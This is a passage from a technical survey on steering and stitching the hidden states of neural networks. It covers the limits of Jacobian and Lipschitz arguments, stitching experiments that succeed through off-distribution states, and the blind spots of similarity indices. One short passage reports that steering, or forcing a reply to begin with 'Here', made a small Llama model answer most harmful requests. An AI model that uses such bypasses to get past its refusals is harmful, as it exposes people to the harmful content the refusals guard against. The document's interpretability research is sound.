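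*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this first-order estimate to argue that nobody can recover a unique steering vector from a model's behaviour. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. The proof needs J to have a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of that null space from the covariance of the hidden states, but covariance measures how much the states vary in each direction, which doesn't show whether the later layers ignore that direction.

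They also tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by adding random unit vectors at right angles to the steering vector. The scores for five traits, such as politeness, hardly changed, with an average effect size of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. This is decent evidence that many directions matter little to the trait being steered, but it reveals little about off-target effects because the classifiers scored only that trait. In another comparison, two sentiment vectors pointing in rather different directions (cosine similarity −0.54) gave similar scores, but that could also happen if neither had much effect.

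Venkatesh and Kurapath limit their proof to the linear approximation and leave the full nonlinear case open. Bounding the remainder requires knowing how fast the Jacobian can change between h and h + δ. If h + δ is off-distribution, data from ordinary inputs won't provide this information.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound does hold for large edits. A function has Lipschitz bound K if

‖ψ(h + δ) − ψ(h)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖

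for all h and δ. With a small enough K, this would give a real certificate. If the model's preferred answer leads every other answer by more than 2K‖δ‖, for example, the edit can't change which answer comes first.

The usual way to find K is to bound each layer separately and combine the bounds. This assumes that every layer amplifies the edit as much as it can, in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. Suppose a change to a block's input changes the block's update by at most the same amount. The skip connection also carries the input change forward, so each block can double it, and for 30 blocks this method gives K = 2³⁰, about a billion. The smallest valid K may be far lower, but it is hard to compute.

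Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to solve the problem by constraining the weights throughout training. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39% for an ordinary baseline. When they loosened the constraints enough to match the baseline, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴, which is valid but too large to rule out anything that could plausibly happen. On one batch of text, the network was far from this worst case, with a largest activation of 160 compared with the baseline's 148,480.

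Less can be proved about ordinary transformers, because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs. As *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains, the known bounds apply only to inputs within a ball of fixed radius, and they weaken as the radius grows. A steering map that lengthens the states may require a larger ball, which gives a weaker bound.

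Even a tight bound on the whole output does not distinguish intended changes from unintended ones. A successful steering map has to change the output, so K‖δ‖ must be at least as large as the intended change, and the bound then also permits an unintended change of that size. Separating the two would require a smaller K for the outputs that are supposed to stay the same.

### A toy network with a silent unit

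Suppose the later layers have two units that take a state (h₁, h₂) as input. The first outputs h₁, and the model shows the target behaviour when h₁ is above 0.5. The second outputs ReLU(h₂ − 2), which is zero unless h₂ is above 2, and controls some unrelated behaviour. On ordinary inputs without the target behaviour, h₁ = 0 and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so the second unit outputs zero.

Adding (1, 0) or (1, 1.5) raises the first unit to 1 on every input, so both shifts produce the target behaviour. They differ in the second unit:

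| Original state | Second unit after adding (1, 0) | Second unit after adding (1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.2) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

The second shift makes the silent unit fire whenever h₂ was above 0.5. A test set containing only inputs with h₂ below 0.5 would not reveal the problem.

The Jacobian doesn't show the problem either, because the second unit is flat at every ordinary state and its derivatives there are zero. The first-order estimate for both shifts is that the first unit rises by 1 and the second doesn't change. More data wouldn't help, since the estimate is the same at every ordinary state. The Lipschitz bound allows for the problem, since under it the second shift can change the second unit by up to 1.5. But the bound would be the same if the threshold were 200 instead of 2, and the shift would then be harmless.

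Smooth activations don't fix this. If we replace ReLU with GELU, the slope at h₂ = 1 is about −0.08, so the Jacobian predicts that the second shift will lower the unit's output by about 0.12, but the output rises by 0.50.

If we know the threshold, the proof is easy. Any shift that raises h₂ by at most 1 keeps it at or below 2, so the unit stays silent. In a real network, we would have to repeat this check for every unit in every later layer and track how the edit changes each unit's inputs.

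Grant and colleagues show that an ordinary difference-of-means vector can also activate a silent unit. In their example, three ReLU units read a four-dimensional state, and the network answers A if their outputs add up to more than zero and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The third unit is silent on all four, so the natural A answers come only from the first two units. Adding the difference of means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), turns both B answers into A. On one of them, the first unit produces the positive score, as it does for one of the natural A states. On the other, the first two units are silent and the whole score comes from the third, a hidden pathway that none of the natural states use.

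The average of the two A states in this example gets a score of zero, so the network would not answer A. The difference of means guarantees only that the mean of B moves exactly onto the mean of A, and the later layers may not treat even that shifted mean as an A.

They then extend the example with a third answer, C, and a context signal from elsewhere in the network. The answer changes from A to C when the signal exceeds 0.75 on the state that fired the silent unit, but only when it exceeds 1.25 on the natural states. Someone who tested the vector only in contexts with a weak signal would see the expected answer every time.

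Grant and colleagues suggest a rough check for harmful shifts. It takes the natural states closest to the steered one, fits a flat surface through them, and treats the part of the steered state that lies off the surface as the shift to test. They warn that the check is especially unreliable for dormant changes, because checking for those would require testing every possible context.

### Steered states that match no prompt

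*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that the usual steering method almost never reaches a state that a real prompt could produce. Steering only to such states might avoid the problems above.

The proofs in this section build on the main theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, which is that two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token, with probability one over the random initial weights. Their proof treats the squared distance between the two hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues show that it isn't zero everywhere by constructing one setting of the weights where the distance is positive. They also prove that, with probability one, a finite number of gradient descent steps doesn't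 move the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

Mishra and colleagues apply the same method to the distance between a steered state and an ordinary one. They consider adding a vector at every token position, and prove three results:

- If the vector is random, the steered state almost surely differs from every state that any prompt produces at that layer.
- The same holds for a difference-of-means vector computed from at least two prompts of each kind.
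- If someone chooses the vector specifically to make a steered state match a prompt's state at one position, the states at the next position almost surely differ.

The first result is unsurprising because a model with a finite vocabulary and context length has finitely many prompts, which produce finitely many states, and a random shift has no chance of landing exactly on one of them. The second is harder to prove because the vector depends on the same weights as the states.

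The theorems assume smooth activations and random starting weights. The second also assumes that some of the prompts used to compute the vector differ in length, and that the prompts of one kind don't all have the same token at any position. Mishra and colleagues say this holds for all practical sets of prompts. Taken literally, the token condition fails for chat models whose prompts all begin with the same marker, though at least part of the proof works with a weaker condition. The theorems also assume exact arithmetic. In a quantized model, which stores numbers at low precision, rounding can make two states identical. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) therefore measures how far apart the states of different prompts are in practice, and finds that this margin is sensitive to such distortions.

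The results don't extend to every steering matrix. If a matrix leaves the states of harmless prompts unchanged, those states still match a prompt.

Mishra and colleagues also tested three small models with an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time. The algorithm recovered the prompts from unsteered states, but failed at the first token on every set of steered states. When they chose the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it did without steering. The search covered only prompts of the same length as the original. They also tried prompts with up to 64 examples of harmful answers. With enough examples, the model stopped refusing, but its states moved further from the steered ones.

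These results don't show that steered states are harmful. The theorems cover only exact matches, so a state that differs from an ordinary one by a billionth would count as unreachable. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered state can come to an ordinary one. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, every ordinary state also differs from the states of all other prompts, so matching no other prompt doesn't make a steered state unusual.

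In a LayerNorm model, a uniform shift can produce an unreachable state, one that no prompt produces, and still leave the output exactly the same. For any given state, all but finitely many sizes of shift do this. In the toy network, (1, 0) and (1, 1.5) would both normally lead to unreachable states, but only the second can fire the silent unit.

The theorems are more useful as a warning about what we can conclude from steering experiments. If a steering vector makes a model misbehave, it doesn't follow that a prompt could put the model in the same internal state. A prompt may still produce the same behaviour through a different internal state. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 98% of harmful requests when it was steered, and to 96% when it was forced to begin its answer with "Here".

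### A bound on stitching error

For stitching there is a theorem that connects the hidden states to the final error. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, consider a linear stitching layer and measure error by the average squared difference from the correct output. Let R be the receiver's own error, K a Lipschitz bound for its late layers, and M the average squared error that remains when the best linear map predicts the receiver's hidden states from the sender's. The error of the best stitched network is then at most

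R + K²M + 2K√(MR) = (√R + K√M)².

The stitched hidden state differs from the receiver's own state by a root mean square of √M. The late layers can amplify this difference by at most K, so it adds at most K√M to the receiver's existing root-mean-square error, √R. The stitched mean squared error is therefore at most (√R + K√M)². If R = 0.04, M = 0.01 and K = 3, the bound is (0.2 + 0.3)² = 0.25. With K = 100 it is about 104, which is useless.

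M is small when the two sets of hidden states are well aligned. Insulla and colleagues express this through kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. The version in the bound weights directions by how much the receiver's states vary in them, whereas standard kernel alignment uses the variation in both networks.

This is the best theoretical argument for direct matching, because it shows that a close enough match at the site guarantees a good result at the output. But the guarantee depends on the same K as before, and we don't have a useful value of K for a deep transformer. It also holds only on average, so a rare input can have a large error. And because it covers only the final error, it doesn't show whether the late layers reached the answer in the normal way.

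For self-stitching, the theorem is trivial, because the best map is the identity and M = 0. If we replace M with the average squared size of the edit, the proof still works for any particular steering map on inputs where the behaviour should stay the same. For a steering vector, that average is ‖b‖², so the result is an averaged form of the Lipschitz bound and has the same weakness.

Insulla and colleagues note that good alignment implies a low stitching error if K is moderate, but a low stitching error doesn't imply good alignment. In the extreme case, the late part of the receiver is a single linear layer. They prove that the best stitched error then equals the lowest error a linear layer could achieve directly on the sender's states. The stitching layer and the receiver's layer combine into one matrix, so training the stitch amounts to training a new output layer for the sender. The hybrid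 can therefore do well even if the receiver's own hidden states are very different from the ones it now receives.

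## Experiments in which a stitch works for the wrong reason

Experiments on image classifiers show that two networks' hidden states can match poorly even when the stitching error is low. Researchers have built accurate hybrids from networks that rely on different features of the image, and even from random vectors that no network produced.

### Stitches between distant layers

Hernandez and colleagues trained 16 small residual networks (convolutional networks with skip connections), 10 to 18 layers deep, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. All 16 reached over 90% accuracy. The researchers then stitched every ordered pair of networks, 256 in all, from each block of the sender to each block of the receiver, whereas Bansal and colleagues joined only corresponding layers. Where the hidden states differed in width and height, the stitch also resized them.

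The hybrid was accurate whenever the sender's layer was at least as deep as the receiver's, relative to the length of each network, contrary to the expectation that each layer would match only one counterpart or perhaps a few neighbours. A late layer could feed an early one, so the data went through much of the processing twice. Stitching an early layer to a much later one worked less well. Untrained networks mostly gave poor hybrids, so the stitches weren't learning the whole task themselves.

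Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. Late layers may keep enough information about the class for the stitch to pass on, or the stitch may be "hacking" the receiver with an unrealistic state that happens to produce the right answer. To test the second explanation, they compared a stitch trained for accuracy with one trained to minimise the distance between its output and the receiver's own state. The output of the stitch trained for accuracy was usually further from that state, as the hacking hypothesis predicts, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than they had hoped, so they left the question open.

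Both explanations could be true. If a late layer has discarded the fine detail of an image, no affine map can restore it. The stitch then has to send the receiver's early layers something other than the detailed state they normally get, even if the class information is intact.

### Detecting off-distribution states

Balogh and Jelasity found more direct evidence that stitches produce unrealistic states. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, and stitched every layer of each network to every layer of the same network. Each layer's best partner should be itself, since the identity map is then a perfect stitch. With direct matching, this was true in 100% of cases. With task-loss matching, it was true in only 63.75% of cases for ResNet-18 and 24.17% for ViT-Ti. Random guessing would give 12.5% for ResNet-18 and 8.3% for ViT-Ti.

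A tiny difference in accuracy can change the result of this test, so a failure doesn't mean that another layer scored much higher. But distant layers often scored as high as the layer itself, which shows that stitched accuracy can't identify layers that perform the same function.

To find out what the stitches were sending, Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector network for each layer. It takes that layer's hidden states as input and first learns to classify the original images from them. Further training then adjusts a quantity called the energy,

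E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)),

where z₁ to z₁₀ are the detector's scores for the ten classes. The energy is low if any score is high. The extra training makes it low for states that come from CIFAR-like images and high for states that come from a collection of 300,000 unrelated images. The final measure is the probability that a randomly chosen stitched state has a higher energy than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 means that the detector can't tell them apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

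For task-loss matching, many of the values were close to 1, even though most of the hybrids were very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. With direct matching, as one would hope, the states looked off-distribution only when accuracy was low.

The self-stitches are the most worrying result for steering. Training started from the direct-matching solution, which is the identity map when a layer is stitched to itself, so the network already worked perfectly. In the vision transformers and towards the end of the ResNets, 30 rounds of training on the task still moved some of these maps far enough for the detector to flag their output. One likely reason is that the usual training loss never reaches zero. Pushing a correctly classified state further in the direction of its class still lowers the loss a little, and the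 loss doesn't penalise leaving the normal range. The same pressure applies to LoReFT, which also learns from the output.

Balogh and Jelasity ruled out resizing as the cause, because the same thing happened in a custom ResNet whose hidden states all had the same width and height. They also found high accuracy when stitching distant layers of vision transformers on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, after only five rounds of training.

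The detector shows that a state is unusual, but not that the later layers process it abnormally. It could flag a shift in the behavioural null space, which has no effect on the output. It could also miss unusual states that don't resemble the states produced by the unrelated images it was trained to reject.

### Colours, noise and birdsong

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, controlled which information each network could use. They added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The receiver learned to classify digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it had to rely on shape. Some senders learned to classify only the colour, and one of these never saw a digit in training. The stitch was a matrix applied at every position in the image, with a batch normalisation layer on either side. After training, batch normalisation is an affine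 map, so the whole stitch is affine.

The stitches were first trained on images where each digit always had its own colour, so either shape or colour was enough to identify it. Every sender worked at every layer. The receiver alone scored 97.8% on these images, and 99.9% when the sender that had seen only colours replaced its first layers. When the two networks swapped roles, the colour network's score rose from 68.6% to 98.5%. Some researchers had taken a stitched score above the receiver's own as a sign that the sender has better representations, but by that reasoning each of these two networks would have better representations than the other.

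A network trained on colour might still pass on information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They fed plain coloured patches to the colour network and stitched it to a receiver trained only to recognise greyscale digits. The stitched network gave every colour its assigned digit with 100% accuracy at every layer, so the receiver's late layers were now sorting colours.

Next they removed the sending network. In place of its hidden states, they used 6,000 noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, one vector per class. These also stitched successfully into the digit network.

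They then repeated the idea with larger networks, including one trained on Stylized ImageNet. Ordinary ImageNet networks rely mostly on texture, but in Stylized ImageNet texture no longer predicts the class, so the network has to use shape. For the birdsong test, the sender processed photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and the receiver had learned to recognise ten kinds of birdsong from pictures of the sound. The table gives the hybrid's accuracy in per cent when the stitch comes before the stated block or layer. The last column gives the accuracy to beat, which is the receiver's unstitched accuracy on its own task or on the sender's, whichever is higher.

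| Sender → receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Last layer | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet photographs → birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

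The birdsong result is weaker than it sounds, because the hybrid beat the standard only when the stitch was just before the last layer. Insulla and colleagues proved that training a stitch there amounts to training a new output layer for the sender. The noise result is much stronger, because the stitch was before block 3 and the states still had to pass through several frozen nonlinear layers. The hybrid sorted 1,000 meaningless clusters into the 1,000 ImageNet classes with 96.6% accuracy.

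Athanasiadis and colleagues reproduced the problem on CIFAR-10. They trained the sender on images in which the colour of a few added pixels revealed the class, and it did little better than chance on normal images. It still stitched well into the deep layers of a normal CIFAR-10 network, whether they trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's output probabilities, its state at the site or its states in later layers. They found the same in other architectures, including vision transformers, at least at the last site before the output layer. They also showed that a stitch can use pixels that reveal the class even when neither network was trained on images containing them.

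Direct matching tends to keep the state within the normal range, so the later layers may well work as usual, but the state can depend on the wrong features of the input. This is less likely in a steered network than in a hybrid of two networks, because a steered network keeps its own early layers. But it can happen if an irrelevant cue predicts the desired behaviour in the fitting data, as topic did in the experiment by Xenos and colleagues.

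### A self-stitch that shifts every answer by one

The experiment most like steering uses one network and one dataset. Smith and colleagues cut a trained digit classifier in two and put a stitch at the cut. They froze the rest of the network and trained the stitch on the same images with every label moved up by one, so a 0 counted as a 1 and a 9 as a 0.

With the stitch in a later layer, the network classified the images by their new labels about as accurately as it had by the old ones (99% for greyscale digits). Stitches in early layers always lost some accuracy on greyscale digits, but a network trained on coloured patches sometimes reached 100% even with the stitch before the first block. Shifting the labels by two or three gave similar results.

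This stitch is a steering matrix that changes nearly every answer.

Just before the last layer, we can write such a map down without any training. Let the class scores be Vh + c, and let P be the matrix that moves each score to the next digit. If the ten rows of V are linearly independent, there is a matrix V⁺ with VV⁺ = I. Define

T(h) = h + V⁺(P − I)(Vh + c).

Applying the last layer to T(h) gives

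VT(h) + c = Vh + c + (P − I)(Vh + c) = P(Vh + c).

Each digit gets exactly the score that the digit before it would have had, so the accuracy on the new labels equals the original accuracy on the old ones. P − I has rank 9, so the map moves the state in only nine directions. An image of a 3 now scores as a 4, but the rest of its hidden state still comes from a 3. The map can also produce negative coordinates, which never occur at this point in an ordinary ResNet because the coordinates are averages of ReLU outputs. The map can therefore shift the answers perfectly while producing states that no ordinary image of the next digit would produce.

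At earlier sites, nonlinear layers follow and no such formula is available, so the success there is an experimental finding. The map may move each 3 to where the 4s normally lie, leaving the later layers to process the changed state as usual, which would be ideal steering. Or it may move each 3 to an unusual state that the later layers also classify as a 4. Smith and colleagues report only accuracy for this experiment, which can't distinguish these two possibilities. In both cases, freezing the later layers did very little to restrict the network's answers.

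Another of their self-stitches shows how accuracy can hide an off-target effect. They stitched the digit network to itself and trained the stitch on the images where colour also identified the digit. Accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. This is a success by the usual standard, because the hybrid did no worse than the receiver. But the identity map would have left accuracy at 97.8%, so the stitch must have changed the answer on at least 1.7% of the images. A steering map meant to leave those answers alone would have failed. Comparing the hybrid's answers with the original network's would reveal the changes, which a check for a drop in accuracy would miss.

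### Why clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work largely because the sender's states form well-separated clusters, one for each class. The stitch only has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the right label, whatever the clusters were originally based on. This is geometrically plausible, because an affine map can send ten cluster centres to any ten points if the centres don't all lie in a flat subspace of fewer than nine dimensions. A convolutional stitch has less freedom, because it applies the same matrix at every position in the image.

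One test of the explanation was to spread out the noise clusters by increasing their radius from 0.5 to 1.0. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0% in a digit network and from 99.8% to 96.6% in a colour network. These drops fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it, since any classifier does worse when its classes overlap more.

Smith and colleagues' experiments with untrained senders, which Bansal and colleagues had used as a control, are more informative. They fed coloured patches to an untrained ResNet-18 and stitched it to the greyscale digit network. The hybrid scored 100% at every layer. A linear classifier could also read the colour perfectly from the untrained network's states, so the random layers had left the colour clusters intact. For greyscale digits, the same kind of classifier's accuracy fell from about 98% at the first block to 83% before the last layer. An untrained sender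 is therefore a useful control only when random layers make the task's classes harder to separate.

Smith and colleagues also estimated the number of independent directions in which the hidden states varied after the receiver's first layer. At two of the five sites, this number differed clearly between senders whose hybrids all did well. This is some evidence that hybrids can be equally accurate without having equivalent internal states.

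### What a failed stitch shows

Not every stitch succeeded. The shape-based Stylized network did badly as a sender to the ImageNet network at every layer, and stitches from noise failed before the first two blocks. Balogh and Jelasity argue that task-loss matching can still show that two representations are not functionally similar. If a method that can exploit unrealistic states still can't make the hybrid work, the two halves are presumably incompatible. Smith and colleagues disagree, because training may have missed a good stitch. When they retried one difficult case, stitching noise into a VGG19 network, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the stitch's starting values.

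Their own table contains an example of a stitch that training missed. Just before the last layer, the hybrid of the Stylized sender and the ImageNet receiver scored 49.2%, but the sender's original output layer scored 56.2% from the same hidden states. A linear stitch followed by the receiver's last layer can reproduce that output layer if the rows of the receiver's last weight matrix are linearly independent. So a stitch that scored about 56% almost certainly existed. It would still have been well below the standard of 76.1%, so the verdict would be the same, but the measured gap was partly due to a failure of training.

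Stitching tests whether any suitable map exists, and Smith and colleagues are right that a failed search can't prove that none does. Balogh and Jelasity's position is still reasonable, because a thorough search that fails makes it less likely that a good stitch exists.

Testing a steering map avoids this ambiguity because W and b are already fixed, so no search is needed. The claim is that this particular map leaves certain behaviours unchanged. If the network's output changes on even one input where it should have stayed the same, the claim is false. Refuting a weaker claim, such as that at most 1% of outputs change, requires a large enough sample. For language models that choose words at random, the comparison should use output probabilities or many samples, so that ordinary variation isn't mistaken for an effect.

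Such a failure is evidence only against that map at that site and strength. A different map might produce the same intended change without the side effect.

### How far this carries over to language models

The experiments on small classifiers show that an affine map can get correct answers out of frozen layers by sending them unusual or meaningless states, but they don't establish how often this happens in language models. Balogh and Jelasity say they don't know how general the problem is, or how it depends on the complexity of the task and the model.

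Smith and colleagues found that fewer classes made stitching easier. With two noise clusters, a stitch into the ImageNet network reached 100% within one round of training. A stitch into a digit classifier only has to sort states into ten groups, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens. A map trained to preserve all of those probabilities on varied text has far fewer ways to succeed for the wrong reason. But steering experiments often score a single behaviour, such as whether the model refuses, which is closer to a classifier with two classes. A steering matrix also has many parameters to fit, with nearly 17 million entries in W for a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates.

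A difference-of-means vector isn't trained on the output, so it can't exploit the later layers as systematically as a trained stitch can, though choosing its strength by looking at the results still tunes it slightly to the output. A steering map trained on the output is much more like a trained stitch.

Something similar happens when language models exchange internal states instead of text. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested Cache-to-Cache, in which a trained connection feeds one model's attention states into another. The connection raised the receiver's accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points on three multiple-choice tests, but replacing each message with one from an unrelated question changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from having the connection, rather than from what the sender had computed about the question.

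The gain from a connection can depend on receiving the right message. Wu and colleagues built their own connection, which passes on the states that the sender forms while drafting an answer, and limited the harm from mismatched messages during training. A small receiver scored 78.0% with the right messages, 36.4% with the wrong ones and 37.5% alone. Other systems fall in between. Zhang and Emu (2026, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*) found that passing hidden states between agents based on Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 15 points. Of these, 8.3 remained when the message came from a different problem, and 6.7 depended on the right message.

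These connections feed the attention layers and are more complex than a single affine map, so they are only a partial parallel. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested something much closer to a stitch and found the opposite failure. They trained a linear map to predict the hidden states of Pythia-410M from those of Pythia-160M, ignoring vector length. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the real states. But when they replaced Pythia-410M's states with the predicted ones, the share of responses containing the right answer fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. Rescaling the vectors to the normal length raised it only to 0.8%. Putting Pythia-410M's own states through the same procedure changed nothing, so the procedure itself didn't cause the drop.

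The accuracy was very low to begin with, and the experiment covers one pair of small models at one layer. Still, it shows that a high similarity score at the site does not guarantee that a language model's later layers can use the state.

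## Comparing hidden states: similarity indices and stricter stitching tests

Zhang and Xin used cosine similarity, which compares one pair of vectors at a time. Researchers who compare networks more often use a similarity index, a single number computed from two networks' hidden states on many inputs. The popular indices ignore certain differences between two sets of states by design, and a steering map can introduce those differences.

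### Three indices and what they ignore

Let X be a table of one network's hidden states, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each coordinate, and let Y hold another network's states on the same inputs. Before comparing the tables, researchers normally centre them by subtracting each column's average from its entries. Recent comparisons of language models such as *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) still do this.

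The most common index is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula gives the same result as listing the dot products between all pairs of inputs in X, doing the same for Y, and taking the cosine similarity of the two lists. CKA is therefore high when the same pairs of inputs have similar hidden states in both networks.

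CCA (canonical correlation analysis) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The simplest index is the average of the resulting correlations ρ₁, …, ρ_p. A variant called PWCCA gives more weight in this average to the combinations that account for more of X.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects X to fit Y as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

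min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*,

where Q ranges over rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first scale both tables to length one, so their distance runs from 0 to 2.

CCA doesn't change if we multiply either table by an invertible matrix. CKA and Procrustes distance don't change if we rotate or reflect either table. Multiplying either table by a positive number also leaves CKA unchanged, and it leaves Procrustes distance unchanged if we scale both tables to length one before computing the distance.

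Kornblith and colleagues give a sensible reason to ignore such changes. If you multiply a layer's states by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the network computes the same function. They still preferred an index that responds to some invertible matrices, partly because of a theorem. If the states have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, any index that ignores all invertible matrices gives the same value for every full-rank table of states. For a language model whose states have 4,096 coordinates, CCA therefore needs more than 4,096 inputs to be informative.

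A steering map changes the states but not the next layer's weights, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Let X hold the original states and Y the steered ones. Each row of Y is Wh + b, where h is the corresponding row of X. Centring subtracts each column's average, which includes that column's entry of b, so b cancels. After centring, Y = XWᵀ.

For a steering vector, W is the identity and the centred tables are equal, so at the insertion site CKA and CCA are exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is exactly 0, however long the vector is. With any invertible steering matrix, every canonical correlation is 1, so CCA and PWCCA are also 1. Erasing a direction completely barely changes CCA, because it lowers only one of the p correlations to zero. With 4,096 coordinates, the average is then 4,095/4,096, or about 0.9998.

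Procrustes distance is insensitive to b because the hidden states are centred in preprocessing. Its definition doesn't include centring, so Klabunde and colleagues list it as sensitive to translation.

Similarity indices can be a poor guide to what later layers do with hidden states. For example, suppose the four states are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the later layers output yes when the second coordinate is positive.

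| Edit | Average CCA | CKA | Procrustes distance | Root-mean-square change | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add (0, 10) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 of 4 |
| Swap the coordinates | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 2 of 4 |
| Multiply the second coordinate by 4 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Set the second coordinate to zero | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 1 | 2 of 4 |

Only one edit lowers CKA much, and it changes no answers, while all the others change some. The plain distance in the fifth column is above zero for every edit, but its size is a poor guide to which edits matter.

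### Measuring after the insertion site

Shifting a hidden state, rotating it or multiplying it by an invertible matrix generally changes the output of the frozen later layers. There are narrow exceptions, such as adding the same constant to every coordinate in a model with LayerNorm. So it makes more sense to compute a similarity index in the later layers than where the map is inserted. A nonlinear layer usually responds to the same shift differently on different inputs, and centring doesn't remove those differences.

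Centring still removes any change that is the same on every input. Suppose a steering vector makes a later block add one fixed refusal vector to the residual stream for every prompt. CKA between the steered and unsteered streams could stay at 1 from the site to the last block while the model refuses everything. To catch this, we also need a direct distance, such as the average of ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖, where h and h′ are the uncentred original and steered states.

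### Testing the indices against what networks can do

Ding and colleagues proposed that a similarity index should be sensitive, meaning it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning it doesn't respond to other changes.

They first tested specificity by comparing BERT language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Layer 7 of one model should be close to layer 7 of another. By PWCCA, the two were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better. By that measure, layer 7 was closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

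To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the directions in which the states vary least. They counted a change as detectable when the index exceeded its typical value between two models with different starting weights. To measure how much information this removed, they trained a linear probe to predict sentiment from the remaining components.

| Index | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% is chance) |
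|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA registered a change only after the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Ding and colleagues attribute this to CKA's formula. If two tables have the same principal directions and differ only in how much they vary along each, Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences in spread, whereas CKA depends on the fourth power of the spread. In the example with four states, the second coordinate varies half as much as the first, so it counts for only a sixteenth as much in CKA, and setting it to zero leaves CKA at 0.97.

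The problem could be severe in some language models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that single coordinates in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach values of about 8,000. In the affected layers of such models, one or two components can account for 50–90% of the variance, so CKA would depend almost entirely on them. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values are only 30 to 40, and it takes hundreds of components to account for the same share.

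Ding and colleagues then replaced these rough tests with a benchmark. They took a set of representations, chose the one with the best accuracy as a reference, and calculated how far each of the others was from it, both in accuracy and by the similarity index. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances is 1 if they put the representations in the same order.

| What varied between models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
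|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | A probe for question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | A probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | A stress test on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | A stress test on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

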